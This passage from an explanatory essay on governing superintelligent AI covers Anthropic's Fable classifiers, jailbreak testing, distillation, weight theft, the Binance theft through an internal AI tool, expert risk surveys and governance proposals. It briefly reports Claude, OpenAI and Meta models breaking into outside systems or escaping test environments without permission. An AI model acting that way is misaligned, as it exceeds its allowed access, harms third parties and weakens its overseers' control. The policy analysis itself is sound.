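On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. To limit misuse, separate AI systems called *classifiers* check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests. Biologists were particularly affected, because most questions in their field went to the weaker model.

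Selected organisations received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as the public product with some of the safeguards lifted. The two versions therefore differed mostly in the filters around the model, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model without those filters.

Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing such techniques completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers first. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days. This makes misuse easier to detect, but business customers have to trust Anthropic with a month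 of their data.

Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government's letter gave no details of the concern behind the order. Anthropic believed the concern was a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later restored access.

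Outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified without seeing the government's evidence. But it cost people all over the world their access to Fable within days of the model's release, including American customers, whom the order didn't exclude. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Publishing Fable's weights would have protected foreign users from exclusion, but it would also have left everyone with a dangerous model if the government was right.

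By October, Anthropic had introduced three access tiers for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. Tiers can reduce both misuse and exclusion compared with a single rule for everyone, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### How long exclusive access lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic competes with these companies and had a commercial reason to present its own caution favourably, but the forecast fits the pace of recent progress. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest models on sale and further behind the models that leading companies haven't released.

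The delay gives defenders time to prepare. Six months is plenty for a web browser that updates itself, but very little for a water pump controller that staff update once every few years. Anthropic reported in June that the main obstacle had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing all the ones AI had found. Better AI at the companies with access therefore wouldn't automatically make the pump safer.

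A rival can shorten the delay through *distillation*, in which it sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to produce similar responses. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. The resulting model may be weaker than the original and may not have the same safeguards.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had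 narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation helped, because companies don't publish everything they train on. A company can't sell a model's answers without also giving its rivals something to learn from, which matters for control. Fable has classifiers meant to catch distillation, but a rival could spread its requests over many accounts that look like ordinary customers. A state that kept a superintelligence for its own use would avoid this problem, but would exclude nearly everyone.

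### Theft of model weights

A rival who stole a model's weights would have the complete model without having to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might obtain them. They also described five levels of security, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations, and concluded that nobody could yet reach the highest level. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not states that made a determined effort to target the company.

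One of Anthropic's protections relies on the size of the weights. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and the data centre lets only one megabyte per second out to the internet. Copying the whole model out would take more than 11 days, which gives the company a chance to notice. This doesn't help against somebody who can raise the limit or carry a disk out of the building.

Security at this level also slows a company's own researchers, who need to work with the weights. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who secures its weights bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while society as a whole benefits. Companies are therefore likely to spend less on security than the public would want.

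A single state might protect the weights better than a company could, since it has its own intelligence services and can restrict where staff travel and whom they meet. But a superintelligence controlled by one state would also be the most valuable target its rivals have ever had. Building the model into infrastructure makes protection harder if each device carries a locked copy, because a thief can buy a device and take as long as necessary to break the lock.

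### The Binance theft

Hijacking a system that is already running can be easier than stealing its weights. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update* stated on 30 October that its partners had frozen about half the money and that it would cover all losses. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, rejected the accusation.

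On 3 November, Binance published more detail about the operation, which may have begun as early as June and included fake job interviews that led employees to run malicious software. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools on 20 October to gain more powerful access. They later used that access to carry out the theft.

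People disagreed about how much AI had mattered. Before Binance published these findings, a commentator called the theft the start of a "bloodbath of AI hacking", as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes an interview in which Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now". Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets.

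Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, took the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI, and that every other step was a familiar technique and "none of it required a model".

Segal's account fits the published findings better. Binance's findings don't establish that the attackers needed AI, though they may have used it to prepare, and Zhao may be right about hacking in general. Blaming AI is also convenient for a company whose employees ran malicious software and whose permissions let an intruder get so far. Segal has an interest too, since Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls.

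The AI tool apparently didn't rebel, and the thieves didn't need to own it or alter its weights. They needed a way to use it from inside the company, and it had enough access to be useful. Minimizing an AI's permissions therefore limits hijackers as well as the AI. Segal recommended never running unvetted code on a work computer, a precaution that doesn't involve AI.

An embedded superintelligence would be much more valuable to hijack, because it would have access to more equipment and could do more with it. It might also recognise an intruder better than Binance's tool did. But an AI that refused instructions whenever it suspected a hijacking would sometimes refuse its real operators, perhaps in an emergency. Its makers would have to decide how certain it must be of a hijacking before it refuses.

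### How 272 experts rank the risks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Participants did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

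These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
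| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The differences in severity are too small for the order to mean much. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, cyberattacks and weapons came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Spreading AI among many holders tends to increase the first risk and reduce the second. The experts gave both similar chances of causing a catastrophe, with overlapping margins of error, so their estimates aren't a clear reason to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

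The percentages are probably less reliable than the comparisons. The participants specialise in AI risks, and specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do. Some participants volunteered for the study, and as few as 34 people rated some of the risks. The participants answered before the release of Mythos Preview and the Binance theft.

The financial threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime may already cost around $500 billion a year. If an expert added up the losses from many separate attacks, a fifth of that annual total would count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

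Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the experts didn't estimate this combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring it, because the catastrophes probably share causes. For instance, competition between developers could lead to both a careless release and a theft of weights.

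The experts considered the public and AI users most vulnerable to these risks, but held developers of general-purpose models and governments most responsible for reducing them. They rated the companies that supply compute and data as the least vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation and medicine, where the public also bears most of the danger and relies on manufacturers and regulators to prevent it. In those industries, mandatory standards and legal liability give manufacturers a reason to take care even when a competitor doesn't, but AI developers face few comparable rules.

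## What has been proposed for deciding who controls it?

Proposals for who should control a superintelligent AI range from leaving it with the companies that build it to stopping anyone from building it. The table compares seven of them.

| Proposal | Who would hold the weights and compute | Who could stop the AI | What would enforce the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments | The companies, as now | The companies | Boards, auditors and public pressure |
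| National project | One government or its contractors | That government | Its own laws and courts |
| International project | A joint body | Its members, by vote | A treaty |
| Widely held investment | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | The companies and their home government | Company law and property law |
| Deterrence | Rival states or their companies | The holder, or a rival through sabotage | The threat of sabotage |
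| Ban | Nobody | Governments, before anyone builds it | Inspections and tracking of AI chips |
| Wide distribution | Many people and organisations | Each holder, but only for its own copy | Holders keeping each other in check |

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX owns, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for four layers of checks at each company:

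- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that tests whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator who tests them independently.
- An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The wording on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment.

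The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

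The same parties keep all six points of control. Auditors gain information but no power to stop a model. A board committee could press management to stop one, but at Meta and SpaceX a single shareholder can replace the board. Amazon and Microsoft, which have the largest shares of the cloud market, didn't sign.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) as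 a step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

People in the room also disagreed about the accord. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks already treated it as a success (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This supports the critics, because an internal team doesn't help much if executives can ignore it. An outside auditor is harder to ignore, but under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board.

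Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead. Some of that may come through the courts. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its models' hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. A successful suit would give AI companies a financial reason to keep their agents under control, though only after someone had been harmed.

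The federal government may also have more control than the word "voluntary" suggests. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, it finished an earlier framework for the most capable models in August but kept the text private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. The Center for American Progress calls such a programme voluntary "in name only". In June, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market, and OpenAI knew this when it agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If that reading is right, the president already has some power to stop a model, but companies and the public can't see the rules for using that power.

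### A national project

A government could instead build superintelligence itself, or pay companies to build it under its direction. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme would have funded AI and cloud companies through long contracts, so the companies might have kept the weights. A few months earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted a more centralised project in *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could protect the technology from foreign spies.

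One advantage of a national project is that voters would know whom to hold responsible. A project well ahead of its rivals could also use some of its lead to work on safety, which is hard for companies only months apart.

The main criticism is that the government would be enforcing limits on itself. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, two of the writers who warned of AI-enabled coups, examined whether the Western projects should merge. They were unsure whether a merger would speed up or slow down the race with China, or whether it would improve security. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, which was their main reason for tentatively opposing it. Giving the courts and the legislature access to the project could reduce this danger.

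### From inspectors to a joint project

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence in *Governance of superintelligence*, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests. Companies would keep the model weights, but the authority could restrict how they used their AI. The three also suggested that governments might merge the leading efforts into one project, or agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year.

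The International Atomic Energy Agency is a sobering precedent because it can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't force a state to comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. AI inspectors might have much less time to report a violation, because copying a model takes hours or days, while building a bomb takes years.

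A joint project would go further than inspections, because member states would own the AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, by law or in practice, and from designing it to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

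Intelsat began in 1964 with temporary agreements that the members replaced nine years later, so they didn't have to settle everything at the start. Each member's votes depended on how much it invested. Comsat, the American member, began with 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States therefore needed some allies to agree to those decisions, and no decision could pass without the United States. A country that leads in AI might accept such a rule, and its partners would still have a veto.

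But votes don't give partners physical control. Comsat also managed the satellites during those first years, and an AI project might similarly run on American chips with mostly American staff. If the United States seized the data centres, its partners' votes would matter little unless the partners could withhold something the project needed. The Netherlands and Taiwan might be able to, since both are essential to making advanced chips.

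A monopoly also requires everyone outside the project to stop developing AGI. The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat, and in 1971 it set up a rival network. The rival satellite network did no great harm, but a Chinese AGI project outside the treaty would defeat the purpose of the monopoly.

### Britain's planned compact and China's position

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

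- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain is offering other countries the institute's help with testing. Companies would keep the weights and compute. The compact could give outside experts more access than the White House Accord does, but only if governments make that access a legal right. The announcement includes no penalties.

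The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus, so either could block one. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though he and Xi Jinping had made progress at a summit (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

China says it wants international rules for AI. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems' whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models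 already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

This position is closer to Burnham's than Trump's is. But China also promotes open-weight models and wants poorer countries to have more access to AI. To keep dangerous models under control, Chinese officials would presumably have to restrict the publication of models above some level of capability, and a common standard could help by setting that level.

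### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes working with companies rather than replacing them. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would be free to buy shares in them. The home government would set safety rules, the companies would have stronger corporate governance, and legal protections would make it harder for the state to seize them. Countries could add international agreements where useful and feasible.

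Bostrom describes open global investment as "basically the status quo", though he says today's arrangements only partly match the model. He doesn't have great confidence in it but thinks it should be compared with more ambitious alternatives. Its main attraction is that it relies on property law, which courts have tested for centuries. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* notes that the model could involve one company or many, most likely in the United States. A country that owned part of a foreign AI company would also have less reason to sabotage it.

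The weakness is that people can own a share of the profits without having any control, as Anthropic's public shareholders have found. The stronger corporate governance that Bostrom calls for could address this by limiting shares that give founders extra votes, but votes would still go to people with money to invest.

People's profits would be unequal for the same reason. Suppose a charity bought 10% of an AI company worth $2 trillion and divided the shares equally among the world's eight billion people. Each person would get $25 worth. Those shares could become valuable if superintelligence multiplied the company's value a thousand times, but an investor who had bought $1 million of shares would still have 40,000 times as much.

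Foreign investors need to know that the American government won't simply take the company, but protecting it from seizure could also prevent a takeover that might be necessary in an emergency. The law could allow a temporary takeover with compensation, as it does for land and factories, but investors would then have to trust the government's definition of an emergency.

### Deterrence between states

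Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival states will stop each other from getting sole control. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. Each state expects this, so it holds back. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in roughly this situation, and proposes making it more stable through clearer threats, inspections and data centres far from cities. It also proposes keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists.

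They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, because a large and visible race for superintelligence would provoke exactly this kind of attack.

When would a rival attack? Let *L* be the rival's loss if the project gives its owner dominance, *q* the chance that this happens without sabotage, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *K* the cost of the attack, including the risk of war. If the rival minimises its expected loss, it attacks when

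*s* × *q* × *L* > *K*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *q* is 20%, and the owner trains the AI in one data centre that the rival has an 80% chance of disabling. Attacking is then worth any cost up to 16. If the owner spreads the training over five sites, and the rival must disable all five with an independent 80% chance at each, the chance of success, *s*, falls to about 33% and the limit falls to 6.6, which makes the threat less credible. This calculation leaves out the possibility that an attack only delays the project.

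Analysts at RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons soon after the paper appeared. A state knows when nuclear missiles have hit it, but *q* is a guess about research that its rival is trying to hide. A state starts a needless war if it guesses too high and acts too late if it guesses too low. The danger grows if automated research can turn a small lead into a vast one within months.

Even if this arrangement were stable, it would leave most people without a say. Governments able to spy on and sabotage AI projects would have a veto, and other governments would depend on the decisions of those that do. The arrangement may be more useful for explaining why rivals would accept inspections than for controlling AI permanently.

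### A ban or a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon.

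Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted a treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitored smaller ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

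A fixed limit on compute would gradually stop working. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't detect research as easily as they can count chips in a building. It would also be the most intrusive, and whoever policed it would have considerable power over science.

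A ban would also leave open who controls superintelligence later. Someone would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus and the public had agreed, and someone would have to do the safety research in the meantime. If governments licensed one laboratory to do that research, the ban could turn into an international or national project. A ban might be a better route to such a project than a race, because the public would have had time to discuss the terms.

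Critics also argue that a ban would delay benefits such as new medicines. Supporters reply that specialised AI can provide many of these. The stronger practical objection is that neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to anything like this. Amodei and others in the industry have called for a less demanding version, in which companies slow down together.

### Wide distribution

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, fears one person or group controlling a powerful AI as much as he fears an uncontrolled AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for *d/acc*, short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. This means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as secure software, air filtering and early disease detection. In his view, if defence is strong enough, many people can have powerful AI and none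 of them can destroy or dominate the rest.

Other advocates put more emphasis on publishing models. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta now keeps the weights of its strongest models private, which suggests that distribution that relies on companies' goodwill can end when their interests change.

The main objection is that misuse becomes more likely as more people or groups hold the technology. Buterin's answer depends on defensive technology arriving in time. That may happen in software, which companies can update overnight, but probably not in biology, where fitting better ventilation in every school would take many years.

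In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) warned that sharing source code and scientific results might tighten the race as advanced AI approached, and that a developer that paused for safety could then lose. Openness about safety methods and goals seemed good to him in both the short and the long term.

Buterin has since accepted that defence may need more time. In January 2025 he suggested building industrial AI chips to run only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed a permission every week. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't shut down the chips in only one country. In an emergency they could cut the world's available compute by 90% or more for a year or two.

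This is a clever way to create a power to stop AI that is hard to use for domination. But it is still a central point of control, and any one of the three bodies could stop the AI by refusing to sign. A body could also fail to sign by accident. If each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in any week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 14%. A grace period of a few weeks would nearly eliminate accidental shutdowns, but it would also let a dangerous AI run for that much longer.

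### How Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn would judge the proposals

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask what is unusual about superintelligence as a policy problem and derive considerations that should get extra weight as a result, but they don't recommend a particular institution. They call their approach a "vector field" because the considerations indicate directions for improvement from many starting points rather than one ideal destination.

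Their criteria fall into four groups. The efficiency criteria are fast progress towards the benefits, AI safety, limited turbulence, and the ability to stabilise the world if nothing less would prevent a catastrophe. On allocation, they want everyone to benefit, since everyone bears the risk. They also want *magnanimity*, which means satisfying many different values where abundance makes this easy, and some continuity with existing rights and expectations. The third group concerns digital minds, which might deserve moral consideration and could multiply very quickly. The fourth concerns the people in charge, who should be responsible and wise.

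An international project with a monopoly conflicts directly with wide distribution. The table applies the criteria to both.

| Criterion | International monopoly | Wide distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress | Slower, because nobody competes | Faster, because many people can build on the models |
| AI safety | More time to test, but one mistake could affect everyone | Many people can look for faults, but competition leaves less time |
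| Power to stabilise the world | Strong | Very weak |
| Limited turbulence | The project can release new abilities gradually | Abilities spread as soon as somebody publishes them |
| Benefit for everyone | Depends on the members' votes | Broad, but greater for people with more compute |
| Magnanimity | Depends on which values the members tolerate | More room for different values |
| Continuity | Existing AI companies lose their main business | Existing companies and states remain, with more competition |
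| Treatment of digital minds | Inspectors could check one project | Nobody could check every copy |
| Growth in digital minds | The project could limit copying | No effective limit |
| Responsibility and wisdom | Members can select the leaders, well or badly | Nobody selects the holders |

The monopoly does better on more of the criteria, but this doesn't show that it is better overall, because the criteria have no agreed weights. Most of its advantages come from its power to impose decisions on everyone. A tyrant who captured the project would inherit that power, and magnanimity and benefit for everyone could then both be lost.

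The choice depends largely on whether defenders with their own copies of the AI could stop a catastrophe, or whether someone would need the power to stabilise the world. Evidence about how well people can defend against engineered diseases and cyberattacks would therefore help settle the dispute more than further argument about institutions.

### Whom the public trusts

People in many countries don't trust the parties that have the most control. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024, published in April 2025, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

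In the first half of 2025, Pew also asked people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 outside the United States, whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 55% for their own government, 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This is a problem for proposals to put an American or Chinese national project in charge of a technology that affects everybody. But the question was about regulation, and people who trust the EU to write rules might not want it to own a superintelligence.

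International rules are more popular. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of those surveyed, 76% wanted international laws on AI, 71% wanted government and industry to regulate it together, and 69% wanted their national government to regulate it.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 about AI that surpasses humans, which it campaigns to ban. Of those polled, 64% said that nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who said "not yet" with people who said "never", so the majority looks more united than it is. The result is still hard to reconcile with the current race to develop such AI.

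### Which proposals would work for embedded AI?

Nearly all these proposals depend on having a developer to audit or a data centre to inspect. That works for an embedded AI that runs in its maker's cloud, but less well when a utility has altered an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, because the utility didn't sign the White House Accord and an audit of the original model wouldn't cover the altered copy.

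The shareholders in Bostrom's proposal would own the company that made an embedded model, but would have no more say than other investors over how a water utility used it. National and international projects would have the same difficulty once they released copies of their models. A project could avoid this by keeping its model in its own data centres and selling only the answers, but then much of the world's infrastructure would depend on one institution.

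Deterrence becomes more dangerous when AI is built into infrastructure, because the same data centre might train a military AI and run hospitals. *K* would then include the deaths of patients. Buterin's brake has a related problem because it exempts consumer hardware. A thermostat with its own model would keep running while a hospital that relied on a data centre lost its AI.

The most useful proposals come from outside the debate about superintelligence. Burnham's announcement also covered a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for essential services such as health, energy and water. The bill would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Those duties would apply to whoever runs the service, whichever AI model it uses. Google DeepMind's proposed rules for agent markets likewise tie each agent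 to a legal owner rather than to a single developer.

A ban would be easiest to enforce before anyone had built the system into infrastructure. Inspectors could stop a training run in a data centre, but once thousands of water utilities had installed the finished model, the inspectors would have to find every copy and provide a replacement to keep the water running.
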